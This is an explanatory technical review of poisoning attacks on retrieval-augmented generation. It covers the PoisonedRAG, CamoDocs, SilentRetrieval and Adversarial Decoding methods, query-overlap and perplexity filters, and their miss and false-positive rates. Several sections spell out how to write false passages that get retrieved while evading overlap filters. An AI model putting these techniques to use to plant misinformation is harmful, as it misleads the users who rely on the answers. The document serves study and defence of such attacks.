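# Fluent poisoned passages that avoid the query's wording, and why query-overlap filters miss them

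## How can one passage change an AI system's answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents for a question, and a language model answers from them. Developers adopted RAG because a language model on its own has no information from after its training data ends and sometimes makes facts up. The fetched documents give it current or specialised material to work from, but anyone who can write into the document collection also gains some control over the answer. A poisoned passage is text that an attacker plants in the collection to make the system give the answer they want.

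### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks an AI system in which year the Varn Bridge, an invented example, opened. Before anyone asks the question, software indexes the system's documents by cutting them into short passages and storing a searchable form of each. For a test chatbot in *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) cut English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each.

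The retriever scores the passages against the question and returns the k best, where k is small (Zou and colleagues mostly used five). The software puts only those passages and the question into a prompt, with an instruction to answer from that context, and the language model generates the answer. If one of those passages comes from a county history and gives 1931 as the opening year, the model will probably answer "1931".

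Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG and defences against them, write the two live steps like this:

- Retrieval: R(q, D) = the top k documents in D, ranked by σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ))
- Generation: y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the question, D the collection, F the language model, P the standing instructions and y the answer. E is an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called the text's embedding. One can picture an embedding as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The encoder is trained so that the arrows for a question and a passage that answers it point in similar directions. The function σ measures how similar two arrows are.

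Two versions of σ are common. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so both direction and length count. Cosine similarity divides out the lengths, so only direction counts. Suppose the question's embedding is (1, 0), and two passages have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (2.4, 3.2). The dot products are 0.8 and 2.4, so the second passage ranks first. The cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, so under cosine similarity the first passage does. An attacker can exploit the dot product, because a passage with a very long embedding can score well without being especially close to the question in meaning. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 attacks and found dot-product retrieval particularly vulnerable.

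A retriever that uses embeddings is called a dense retriever. The older kind, the lexical retriever, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. BM25 is the standard example. If a passage reports that traffic first crossed the river at Varn in 1931, BM25 can match the name and very little else. A dense retriever can rank the passage near the top because "traffic first crossed" means much the same here as "open" in the question. Some systems run both kinds and merge the results, which is called hybrid retrieval.

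### What the attacker can do

Research on these attacks usually assumes an outsider who can only add text to a source that the system reads. The outsider might edit a Wikipedia page, post a fake news story or put up a website that the system's crawler will visit. An insider could do the same to a company's private files. Zou and colleagues cite what they call a conservative estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

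The attacker chooses a target question and a target answer in advance, but cannot change the retriever or the language model. In the setting that Zou and colleagues use, the attacker also cannot read the collection or send queries to the language model. The attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever in the black-box setting, but has its internal parameters in the white-box setting. The white-box setting is realistic where a product uses a public model. NVIDIA's ChatRTX, for instance, ships with a retriever that anyone can download.

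A poisoned passage, in the sense used here, states something false in the way a document would state it. It need not contain any instruction to the model. Prompt injection, a related attack, hides a command in the document ("when asked this, answer that"), which defenders can look for.

### Two conditions

Zou and colleagues derive two requirements from this set-up. Under the retrieval condition, the retriever must rank the passage among the top k for the target question, because otherwise the passage never enters the model's prompt. Under the generation condition, the passage must lead the model to give the target answer once it is in the prompt. They test the generation condition by giving the model the passage alone, reasoning that a passage that produces the target answer by itself is more likely to produce it alongside other passages.

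Their comparison with simpler attacks shows that neither condition is sufficient on its own. They planted five texts for each target question and measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer. One attack planted only copies of the question. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions paired with a Wikipedia collection, those copies took all five retrieved places, but the ASR was 3%. Another attack planted strings optimised to push a language model towards the target answer. The retriever returned none of them, and the ASR was 2%.

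### From gibberish to readable text

Early work focused on getting the passage retrieved. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) started from an ordinary passage and repeatedly swapped single tokens (words or fragments of words) for others that made it more similar to a group of questions. They used the retriever's gradients to choose the swaps. They built fifty such passages from the Natural Questions dataset and inserted them into other collections, where the passages reached the top 20 results for 94.1% of questions in a finance dataset and 97.2% in one drawn from the forum Quora.

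"Success" in those figures means that at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20, not that the system's answer changed. When Zou and colleagues ran the same kind of attack against a full RAG system, its passages filled 99% of the retrieved places on Natural Questions but produced an ASR of only 1%. The figures also come from one retriever, the basic form of Contriever. In the dataset they were built for, fifty passages reached 18.8% of questions with DPR and 34.3% with ANCE. The attack failed completely against BM25, whether Zhong and colleagues reused the passages made for Contriever or optimised new ones against BM25 directly. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, largely reproduced the results, but found that the passages carry over poorly to a retriever the attacker has not seen and that the attack is weaker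 against more recent retrievers.

The passages were also gibberish. One built for basketball questions contains "rookie", "russell" and "bulls" in a string of unrelated words. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, separated such passages from real Wikipedia text almost perfectly. Zhong and colleagues warned that later attackers might evade this kind of detection by producing fluent text.

PoisonedRAG (Zou and colleagues, released in February 2024 and published at USENIX Security in August 2025) uses a language model to write the false passage. The attacker checks that the passage produces the target answer and, if it doesn't, asks for another. This took between one and three tries on average. In the black-box version, the attacker then puts the target question before the text so that the passage is retrieved. With five passages per question added to a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones,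 the attack success rate on Natural Questions was 97%. Across eight language models and three datasets, the black-box success rates ranged from 88% to 99%, with 20 of the 24 combinations at 90% or higher.

Part of that success comes from how it was scored. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the target answer appeared anywhere in the output, even if the model placed the false claim "in an alternate universe" and then gave the correct answer. When people checked the answers instead, the success rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. Zhang and colleagues, who used a language model as judge, measured 62% on Natural Questions and 81% on the other two datasets. Their retrieval score on Natural Questions was the same as in the original paper (0.96), so the gap there must come from the answering model or the scoring.

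An attack also succeeds less often when the collection contains more passages with correct answers. Zhang and colleagues added many such passages to each of their five datasets, and in the largest versions the attack success rate (ASR) fell to between 3% and 11%. Most of the poisoned passages no longer ranked in the top k. An ASR measured on a question that only one or two legitimate passages answer will therefore overstate the danger for a question that hundreds answer.

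All of these results involve several planted passages per question, but the PoisonedRAG technical report also has figures for fewer. With exactly one poisoned passage among the five retrieved, the black-box ASR was 48% on Natural Questions, 54% on HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and 44% on MS-MARCO (questions paired with web documents). So one passage in five changed about half the answers. The other four may be about the right subject but never mention the fact in question, which helps the attacker. In later work that builds on this, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricts the attacker to one planted text per question, and *One Shot Dominance*, by Chang, Li and colleagues, describes an attack that poisons a single document.

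### Measuring a filter

The obvious defence is a filter that removes suspicious retrieved passages before the model reads them. The filter's miss rate is the share of poisoned passages it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean passages it removes. If a test contains 200 poisoned and 1,000 clean passages, and the filter removes 150 of the poisoned and 50 of the clean, its miss rate is 25% (50 out of 200) and its false-positive rate is 5% (50 out of 1,000). Even at that false-positive rate, a system that retrieves five clean passages for every question would lose one of them on about every fourth question.

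Most filters give each passage a suspicion score and remove those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more poison but also removes more clean text. The chosen threshold and the two error rates it produces are the filter's operating point. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. For example, if two poisoned passages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the poisoned passage scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give about 0.5. A filter with a respectable AUROC can still be unusable if the only thresholds that catch most of the poison also remove a lot of clean text.

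Perplexity, a widely used suspicion score, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, so the geometric mean is its cube root, 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. If each token had a probability of 1/100, the perplexity would be 100. Ordinary prose tends to score low and scrambled words high, which is why this kind of check worked so well on the 2023 passages.

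### Fluent text and text that avoids the question's words

It is easy to assume that a passage which reads naturally has also stopped repeating the question. The two properties are separate, and different filters look for them. Perplexity responds to how a text reads. Lexical overlap, the amount of wording a passage shares with the question, comes from comparing the two texts word by word. The Varn Bridge can illustrate all four combinations, with 1948 as the false date:

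| | Repeats the question's words | Mostly avoids them |
|---|---|---|
| **Reads fluently** | "In which year did the Varn Bridge open? The Varn Bridge opened in 1948." | "Traffic first crossed the river at Varn in 1948." |
| **Reads as gibberish** | "varn which open lantern bridge year tariff open" | "span inaugurated pier quartz crossing toll" |

PoisonedRAG's black-box passages belong in the top left cell because they are readable and open with the target question word for word, a practice known as query inclusion. The white-box version replaces that opening with a garbled string containing fragments of the question, while the rest of the passage stays readable. Zhong and colleagues' passages are gibberish and don't quote a question, although they contain words from the topic.

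A camouflaged passage is a poisoned passage written without query inclusion and made to resemble an ordinary document. Its writer is aiming for the top right cell, but the term describes only how the passage was made, so we still have to measure how fluent it is and how much wording it shares with the question. Even the example in the table contains the name "Varn", which a passage about the bridge could hardly avoid.

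The attack can still work without the copied question. Zou and colleagues also planted their false texts without the question in front. On Natural Questions, the retriever then returned about half as many of them as it had of the full passages, and the attack success rate (ASR) dropped from 97% to 69%. On HotpotQA, the ASR stayed at 99% or above. These texts were not written to avoid the question's wording, so many of them probably still shared much of it.

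## What does a query-overlap filter catch?

A query-overlap filter removes retrieved passages that share too much wording with the question. It runs after retrieval, because the comparison needs the user's question. It works well against early attacks, most of which put the question itself into the passage.

### Why attackers copied the question

Zou and colleagues handle the retrieval and generation conditions separately, by building each PoisonedRAG passage from two parts:

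- P = S ⊕ I

The symbol ⊕ means joining two texts end to end. The content part, I, is the false text that produces the target answer. After writing I, the attacker chooses the retrieval part, S, so that the whole passage is close to the question and I still produces the target answer.

An attacker who can't see or query the retriever can't compute a good S, but the question itself is a safe guess. If the retriever uses one encoder for questions and passages and ranks them by cosine similarity, the question's similarity to itself is the maximum of 1. Adding I lowers the score, but usually not by enough to push the passage out of the top results. Retrievers that use the dot product or two separate encoders don't guarantee that the question is its own closest match, so the attacker has to assume it.

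*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* makes that assumption explicitly. Its one-passage attack, CorruptRAG, also uses the question as the retrieval part, then adds a claim that sources giving the correct answer are out of date. *HijackRAG* (2024) describes an attack that plants commands for the model. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, a study of how poisoned test sets affect filters' measured performance, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) document that this attack also copies the question.

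Kumar and Sahaym report that PoisonedRAG's passages for Natural Questions have a median length of 36 words, against 28 for the generated texts alone, so the question makes up roughly a fifth of a typical passage. Zou and colleagues' published archive stores only the generated texts, and their code adds the question later. Anyone who tests a filter on the archive without running the code is therefore using passages with no copied question.

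### Four measures of overlap

The strictest measure is verbatim containment. Kumar and Sahaym put both texts in lower case, strip the punctuation and collapse repeated spaces (written "norm" below), then check whether the whole question appears in the passage:

- C(q, x) = 1 if norm(q) is an unbroken stretch of norm(x), and 0 otherwise

For the question "In which year did the Varn Bridge open?", a passage that begins with exactly those words scores 1. If the attacker changes "which" to "what", the passage scores 0.

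A sliding-window comparison tolerates small changes of that kind. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, move a window as long as the question along the passage, one character at a time, and keep the best score:

- sim(a, b) = 2M / (|a| + |b|)
- L(q, x) = the largest value of sim(q, window) over all windows in x

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two texts in characters, and M is the number of characters they share in the same order, allowing gaps. M approximates the length of their longest common subsequence. If the passage is shorter than the question, the software compares the two whole texts. Jung and colleagues remove any passage that scores 0.8 or higher.

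The Varn question has 39 characters, so a window must match at least 32 of them. The version with "what" matches 36 and scores 0.92, so the filter removes it. On its own, the sentence "The Varn Bridge opened in 1948." matches 20 characters ("the varn bridge open"). It is 31 characters long, so its score is 40/70, or 0.57, and the filter keeps it.

Word coverage ignores order altogether. If W(q) is the set of different words in the question, then:

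- V(q, x) = |W(q) ∩ W(x)| / |W(q)|

The Varn question has eight different words. The passage "The Varn Bridge opened in 1948." contains four of them and scores 0.5. "Traffic first crossed the river at Varn in 1948." contains three and scores 0.375, although two of those three are "the" and "in". A long passage can also score high by accident because it has more words that could match the question's.

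The loosest measure, frequency density, comes from Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A small language model reads the question and one passage and drafts an answer, a. The software then counts how often words from the question or the draft answer occur in the passage:

- F(q, x) = (total occurrences in x of words that match a word in q or a) / (number of different words in x)

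Two words match if their embeddings have a cosine similarity above a threshold, 0.6 by default, so synonyms and inflected forms can count. Suppose matching words occur 12 times in a passage. The passage scores 0.15 if it has 80 different words and 0.4 if it has 30. The default filter removes passages that score 0.2 or more, so it would keep the longer passage and remove the shorter one. Length matters because PoisonedRAG passages are short. In Kumar and Sahaym's sample from Natural Questions, the median clean passage had 81 words, more than twice the median for poisoned passages.

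The draft answer also raises the scores of unpoisoned passages. If a passage gives the correct date, the small model's draft will probably contain it too, so the date counts as a matching word.

### How well a filter catches copied questions

Jung and colleagues tested their sliding-window filter on PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and a prompt-injection attack that includes the target question in its instruction. They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and three open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral 8x7B). The system retrieved five passages per question, and a language model judged the answers. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 12% in every combination. The ranges below cover the three models:

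| Attack | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 7.6–9.0% | 6.6–7.3% | 10.2–11.8% |
| Prompt injection | 3.8–7.6% | 4.2–6.0% | 7.4–9.6% |
| CorruptRAG | 4.1–7.6% | 4.0–5.9% | 8.3–9.5% |

Jung and colleagues also ran the three attacks against a perplexity filter set loosely enough to keep all the clean passages. With Llama on HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 65% of questions, the prompt injection on 64% and CorruptRAG on 86%. Against the overlap filter, the same attacks succeeded on 5% to 8% of questions.

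A further comparison confirms that the filter reacts to the copied question. Jung and colleagues' own attack, CamoDocs, leaves the question out and succeeded 75.2% of the time in the same setting despite the filter. When they put the question in front of the same passages, its success rate fell to 7.8%.

Poison that got past the filter may explain few of the remaining successes. A model sometimes gives the target wrong answer even without an attack, most obviously on a yes-or-no question, where every wrong answer is the target answer. Jung and colleagues don't report how often this happens. Edemacu and colleagues do, for 100 questions from each dataset. With a clean collection, GPT-4 gave the target wrong answer on 9% of questions from HotpotQA, 5% from MS-MARCO and 2% from Natural Questions. LLaMA-3 did so on 31%, 31% and 14%. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because Edemacu and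 colleagues counted any output that contained the target answer. They also come from different models and a smaller set of questions, so they can't simply be subtracted from the figures in the table.

Another experiment by Jung and colleagues supports this. In the main test they planted ten PoisonedRAG passages per question but only one for each of the other two attacks. When they planted ten for every attack, again with Llama on HotpotQA, the ASRs under the filter were almost identical: 7.6% for PoisonedRAG, 7.4% for the prompt injection and 7.3% for CorruptRAG. A plausible explanation is that the poison took most of the five retrieved places, the filter removed it, and the model had to guess. Three very different kinds of passage would be unlikely to get through the filter and mislead the model at the same rate.

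A low ASR therefore doesn't mean that the model answers correctly. Jung and colleagues' filter doesn't replace the passages it removes, so an attacker who fills all five places can leave the model with no documents. Llama answered 49.1% of HotpotQA questions correctly with clean documents and 37.2% with none. The gap would be larger on subjects the model did not learn about in training.

The filter lowers accuracy only slightly when there is no attack. On HotpotQA, this clean accuracy fell by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points, depending on the model. On Natural Questions, it fell by about half a point for two models and rose by 0.8 points for the third. The loss on MS-MARCO was larger, at 2.5 to 3.3 points. MS-MARCO's queries were typed into Bing, and web pages may repeat common queries in their headings. That would explain the larger loss, but Jung and colleagues didn't test it. Clean accuracy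 also doesn't measure how many legitimate passages the filter removed, because losing one doesn't lower accuracy if another retrieved passage gives the same answer.

Kumar and Sahaym measured both kinds of error for a simpler filter, which scores verbatim containment and uses word coverage to break ties. They ran it on PoisonedRAG passages in four collections, with 40 test questions in each:

| Collection | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
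|---|---|---|
| General (Natural Questions) | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Medical | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Financial | 0.9% | 29.8% |
| Legal | 7.7% | 2.9% |

The financial result comes from a badly placed threshold. With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, the filter would have missed only 2.2% of the poisoned financial texts. Most of the false positives probably come from the word-coverage term, because clean documents rarely contain a whole question. Kumar and Sahaym examined the data from another group's run of PoisonedRAG and found the target question in all 500 poisoned texts and in none of 9,500 clean ones.

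An attacker can get past both of these filters by paraphrasing the question. Jung and colleagues tried this with all three older attacks, using Llama on HotpotQA. They replaced their character-matching filter with a small language model, Qwen3-4B, which judged whether a passage contained the question or a close paraphrase. The attack success rates were 8.2% for PoisonedRAG, 8.0% for the prompt injection and 6.3% for CorruptRAG, about the same as before. So a filter can catch query inclusion even when the wording changes, but it needs one model call per passage.

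Paraphrasing also barely affected the attack's success against the six other defences in the experiment. PoisonedRAG's average ASR across them was 49.9% with either the exact question or a paraphrase. Attackers copied the question word for word because it was easy, but other wording would have worked just as well.

### FilterRAG

Edemacu and colleagues turned frequency density into a filter called FilterRAG. The system retrieves more passages than it needs, so it can remove some without leaving the context short. It scores each passage, removes those at or above the threshold, and gives the model the best of the rest.

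They tested the filter on PoisonedRAG with four candidate passages per question, two poisoned and two clean, and passed at most two to the answering model. Without the filter, 82.5% to 100% of the passages that reached the model were poisoned, depending on the dataset. With it, the share was 0% on HotpotQA, 1% on Natural Questions and 6.5% on MS-MARCO. For GPT-4, the attack success rate fell from 90% to 9% on HotpotQA, from 82% to 9% on MS-MARCO and from 87% to 3% on Natural Questions. The filtered rates are within four points of how often GPT-4 gave the target wrong answer with no poison.

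The filter also caught most passages from the white-box version of PoisonedRAG, which replaces the copied question with an optimised string. After filtering, poisoned passages made up 0% to 12.5% of those that reached the model. Frequency density can still work here because it counts words throughout the passage, including those in the false statement.

Filtering did not always restore accuracy as well as it lowered the ASR. Against black-box PoisonedRAG, GPT-4 came within four points of its accuracy on a clean collection, but LLaMA-3 remained 9 to 16 points below its own. Edemacu and colleagues conclude that their methods come within 0.2% of an unattacked system, but that figure matches the smallest gap in their results, and the typical gap is larger. They attribute the shortfall mainly to the filter removing clean passages by mistake.

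The result also depends heavily on the threshold. On MS-MARCO, GPT-4's accuracy with a clean collection and no filter was 85.1%. Under attack, with the filter at five different thresholds, Edemacu and colleagues measured:

| Threshold | Poison among passages kept | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 20% | 76.4% |
| 0.4 | 54.0% | 32% | 46.2% |
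| 0.5 | 76.5% | 54% | 28.0% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the ASR by four points but also reduces accuracy by almost 22. Raising it to 0.3 more than doubles the ASR. A defender would have to find the narrow usable range for each collection without knowing what the next attacker's passages will look like.

FilterRAG let more poison through on MS-MARCO than on either of the other datasets, although Edemacu and colleagues suggest that MS-MARCO's longer passages make poison easier to spot. In Kumar and Sahaym's samples, MS-MARCO had the shortest clean passages, with a median of 52 words against about 80 for the other two. Shorter clean passages would have higher densities, closer to those of the poison.

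A second version, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the fixed threshold with a classifier trained on frequency density, perplexity, the probability of the draft answer and the raw count of matching words. It usually preserved more accuracy than the simple filter. With GPT-4 on HotpotQA, it reached 90.5%, against 87.0% for the simple filter and 90.8% for the clean system. But its training data came from the same target questions as the test and included passages that GPT-4o had written to imitate PoisonedRAG's, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform on new questions or attacks.

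Both versions were also tested on an unusual mix of passages, half of them poisoned. Most questions put to a real system retrieve no poisoned passages, so anything the filter removes for those questions is a mistake. Edemacu and colleagues report no false-positive rate, so it is unknown how often the filter would remove clean passages for ordinary questions.

### The shared assumption

These filters all assume that poisoned passages resemble the question more closely than honest documents do. Jung and colleagues argue that people can phrase the same question in many ways, so an honest document will rarely contain one user's exact wording. The small loss of clean accuracy on two of their three datasets supports this. Edemacu and colleagues argue that an attacker's passage needs many words from the question and the target answer, both to rank highly and to change the output. Their evidence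 comes entirely from PoisonedRAG, which was not designed to avoid the question's wording.

A poisoned passage that doesn't copy the question can score the same as a true one. On Jung and colleagues' measure, the false sentence "The Varn Bridge opened in 1948." and the true sentence "The Varn Bridge opened in 1931." both score 0.57.

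## How is a passage retrieved without the question's wording?

A dense retriever ranks passages by what they are about, so a false passage on the right subject can rank well without containing the question. Leaving the question out usually lowers the passage's rank, and the published attacks differ mainly in how they try to make up for this.

### Why meaning is enough

Developers usually train a dense retriever on questions paired with passages that answer them. For each question q, the training software compares the answering passage p⁺ with some other passages and adjusts the encoder to reduce this loss:

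- loss = −log( e^s(q, p⁺) / Σ e^s(q, p) )

Here s is the similarity between two embeddings, and the sum runs over the answering passage and the others. Suppose the answering passage scores 2 and two others score 1 and 0. The fraction is 7.39/11.11, or 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. Raising the first score to 3 reduces the loss to 0.17. Questions and answers often use different words for the same thing, so the encoder also learns to match words that differ but share a meaning.

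This loss doesn't depend on whether the passage is true. The sentence "Traffic first crossed the river at Varn in 1948" differs from the true one only in its year, so the two will have very similar embeddings.

A typical dense retriever also stores only one embedding for the whole passage, so the text around a false claim affects its rank. Suppose the question's embedding is (1, 0) and the false text's is (0.6, 0.8), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the encoder averaged the parts of a passage, adding the question would produce (0.8, 0.4) and a cosine of 0.89. Adding true text about the bridge, with the embedding (0.8, 0.6), would produce (0.7, 0.7) and a cosine of 0.71. If the competing clean passages score 0.65, either addition gets the false text into the results. Real encoders combine words in more complicated ways, but an attacker can still add either the question or related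 true text.

### What the copied question is worth

The simplest way to avoid the question's wording is to use PoisonedRAG's generated texts without the question in front. This removes only the verbatim copy of the question. Kumar and Sahaym measured how much this reduces retrieval of the poisoned passages. For each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, they combined the five poisoned passages with the five clean ones that Contriever had ranked highest, then took the top five of those ten. With the copied question, an average of 4.79 of the top five passages were poisoned, and all five were poisoned for 86 questions. Without it, the average was 2.40, and all five were poisoned for 14 questions.

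Including the question therefore roughly doubled the number of poisoned passages the model would read. Zou and colleagues found a similar drop without it in their own test, but the attack still succeeded on 69% of questions. An attacker who plants five passages can still succeed if half of them aren't retrieved.

In a second test by Kumar and Sahaym, removing the question from the poisoned passages reduced retrieval much less. They used another retriever, kept the top ten results and searched a collection of 24,295 documents. The retriever still returned 93% of the passages, a share called retrieval survival. A poisoned passage is more likely to be retrieved when ten results are kept and the collection is small, and Kumar and Sahaym expect survival to be lower among millions of documents.

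In both tests, the passages kept any question words that the false text happened to use. Kumar and Sahaym made a stricter version for their three specialist collections by also limiting how many of the question's words a passage could contain and padding it to the length of a clean document. The share of passages still retrieved fell to 69% in the financial collection, 50% in the legal one and 18% in the medical one. When the medical passages were padded with ordinary medical prose but not reworded, 84% were still retrieved. Removing the question's vocabulary can therefore reduce retrieval much more than removing only the question itself.

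But survival recovered when the attacker took a real passage from the collection, changed only the target fact and matched the passage's length to the clean documents. These passages survived in 96% of medical cases, 86% of Natural Questions cases and 76% of legal cases. The unchanged text presumably gets the passage retrieved, as the copied question did before. These figures probably overstate the attack's success, because they come from 40 questions per collection, with no more than about 34,000 documents in each.

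### CamoDocs

Jung and colleagues designed CamoDocs to remove two signals. It leaves out the question, and it makes the poisoned passages for one question less similar to each other, because some filters look for tight groups of embeddings. The attacker knows the question and its correct answer but has no access to the retriever or the answering model. The method has four steps:

1. A language model writes benign drafts about the question and its correct answer, and false drafts that support the target answer.
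2. Software cuts the drafts into chunks and pairs each benign chunk with a false one.
3. It replaces some words in the benign chunks to push their embeddings apart. The false chunks stay as they are, so that the claim remains clear.
4. It joins each pair into one passage.

The third step needs an encoder, so the attacker uses a public one as a stand-in for the real retriever. This stand-in is called a surrogate. If eⱼ is the embedding of benign chunk j, c is the average of those embeddings and β is the number of chunks, the software tries to increase:

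- L = (1/β) Σ ‖eⱼ − c‖

This is the average distance from the centre of the group. A small language model rules out the least natural replacements, but the text still reads less naturally. For example, one published sample mentions a "Snapchat County scene".

The objective has no term for the question at all. CamoDocs passages are retrieved because both halves concern the right subject, and the word changes work against this. Jung and colleagues show why with an identity. If xⱼ are the embeddings of the finished passages, c is now their average and q is the question's embedding, then:

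- mean of ‖xⱼ − q‖² = mean of ‖xⱼ − c‖² + ‖c − q‖²

The last term can't be negative, so the passages' mean squared distance from the question is at least as large as their spread around their own centre. For embeddings of length 1, ‖x − q‖² equals 2 − 2 cos(x, q), so the average cosine with the question can't exceed 1 minus half the spread. This limit is 0.9 for a spread of 0.2 and 0.6 for a spread of 0.8. An attacker can separate the passages a little without losing much similarity, but separating them further lowers the maximum average similarity they can reach.

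CamoDocs succeeded against the sliding-window overlap filter on 75.2% of questions from HotpotQA, 40.4% from Natural Questions and 27.7% from MS-MARCO when Llama-3.1-8B was answering. Results for the other two open models were within three points of these. Jung and colleagues also tested two commercial models on HotpotQA with the same filter, and the attack succeeded on 75.5% of questions with GPT-5.4-mini and 72.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

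The MS-MARCO figure overstates the attack's own effect, because the system still gave the target answer on 9% to 12% of questions when the same filter was used against the older attacks. CamoDocs probably changed about 16 to 19 of every 100 answers, and it needed ten planted passages per question to do so.

Jung and colleagues also ran the version with the question in front against other defences, which shows the price of omitting it. The table gives the ASR with Llama, first without the question and then with it:

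| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap filter | 75.2% → 7.8% | 40.4% → 7.2% | 27.7% → 11.9% |
| Removing the two most unusual embeddings | 76.1% → 76.1% | 41.7% → 71.3% | 24.5% → 69.8% |
| A language model judging each passage | 71.2% → 72.6% | 35.7% → 62.4% | 29.1% → 68.2% |
| Answering from each passage separately, then voting | 59.2% → 59.7% | 21.8% → 49.0% | 20.4% → 56.3% |
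| Reranking | 61.8% → 71.0% | 47.3% → 64.1% | 35.0% → 56.4% |

The overlap filter catches the copied question on all three datasets. Under the other four defences in the table, adding the question made almost no difference on HotpotQA, except with reranking. On the other two datasets, it added 17 to 45 points under those four defences, but almost nothing under a filter, not shown in the table, that looks for clusters of similar embeddings. The most likely reason for the gains is that fewer of the passages reach the top five retrieved results without the question. HotpotQA questions often name the people or works involved, so a text about those subjects may already be close enough to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues' results have the same pattern.

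An overlap filter is therefore worth having even though CamoDocs gets past it. The filter forces the attacker to give up a large part of the attack's success on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, but almost none on HotpotQA.

### Searching for text that reads well and ranks well

CamoDocs relies on a passage's subject matter to make it rank well. Other attacks search for wording that ranks well and use a second score to keep the text readable, which removes the gibberish that made the 2023 passages detectable.

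Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, starts with the clean passage that ranks first for the target question. Software changes words in it to increase this quantity:

- sim(E(q), E(d)) − λ · max(0, PPL(d) − τ)

E is the encoder, d is the edited passage and PPL is its perplexity. The limit τ sits near the top of the range for clean passages, and λ is the penalty for each point above it. If λ is 0.05, a passage with a similarity of 0.80 and a perplexity under the limit scores 0.80. Another with a similarity of 0.85 but a perplexity four points over the limit scores 0.65, so the search ranks the first higher. A language model then adds a sentence containing the false claim, written in the style of the passage.

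Qian planted one passage for each of 3,452 questions from Natural Questions in a collection of 361,000 passages. The planted passage ranked in the top ten for 84.6% of questions and in the top five for 76.8%. Llama-2-7B, answering from five passages, endorsed the target answer for 57.5% of questions, as judged by GPT-4. On MS-MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages, the planted passage ranked in the top ten for 81.3% of questions, and the target answer was endorsed for 54.8%. These rates are high for a single passage, but the attacker needs the retriever's gradients. Qian did not compare the attack with MIRAGE and several other recent attacks, citing code availability.

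The search appears to be essential. When Qian skipped it and only added the false sentence to the top-ranked passage, the edited passage reached the top ten for 38.2% of questions, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 14.7%. Qian's explanation is that one added sentence can move the embedding of the whole passage, even if the sentence fits the subject.

That drop is surprisingly large. All of these passages ranked first before the addition. Kumar and Sahaym also started from real documents, but most of theirs stayed in the top ten after a change of fact. Their collections were much smaller, and changing a fact disturbs a passage less than adding a sentence, but these differences may not explain the whole gap. Until someone repeats the experiment, it would be unwise to assume that an attacker needs access to gradients.

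A larger collection helped the defender somewhat. Qian varied the collection's size from 100,000 to 21 million passages, using a sample of 1,500 questions for the largest collections. The share of poisoned passages in the top ten fell from 86.4% to 74.2%, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 59.8% to 41.5%. The ASR may have fallen more than the share of poisoned passages because the other places in the top ten held more useful clean passages.

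### Aiming at a topic

All of the attacks above require the attacker to know the question. *Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) instead targets a whole class of questions, such as everything users might ask about one product or news story. The attacker doesn't know the exact wording of these questions, so they can't copy it into the passage.

Their method writes an ending for a false document one token at a time. At each step a language model proposes continuations, and the software keeps those with the best combined score for readability and retrieval. To score readability, it asks a model whether the text is readable and compares the model's preference for "yes" and "no". The retrieval score is the average similarity to a set of sample questions:

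- S = (1/|Q|) Σ sim(q, p ⊕ a)

Q is the set of sample questions, p is the false document, and a is the ending. This needs only the retriever's embeddings, which an attacker can often buy through a public service.

Zhang and colleagues took 20 documents from a collection of misinformation and had GPT-4o write 20 questions about the topic of each. They used ten of the questions to build a new ending for the document and kept the other ten for testing. When mixed with MS-MARCO passages, the original documents reached the top five for 4.5% of the test questions with Contriever and about 17% with two newer retrievers. With the new endings, the rates rose to 33.5%, 34.0% and 43.0%. The experiment measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show how often the false document would change an answer.

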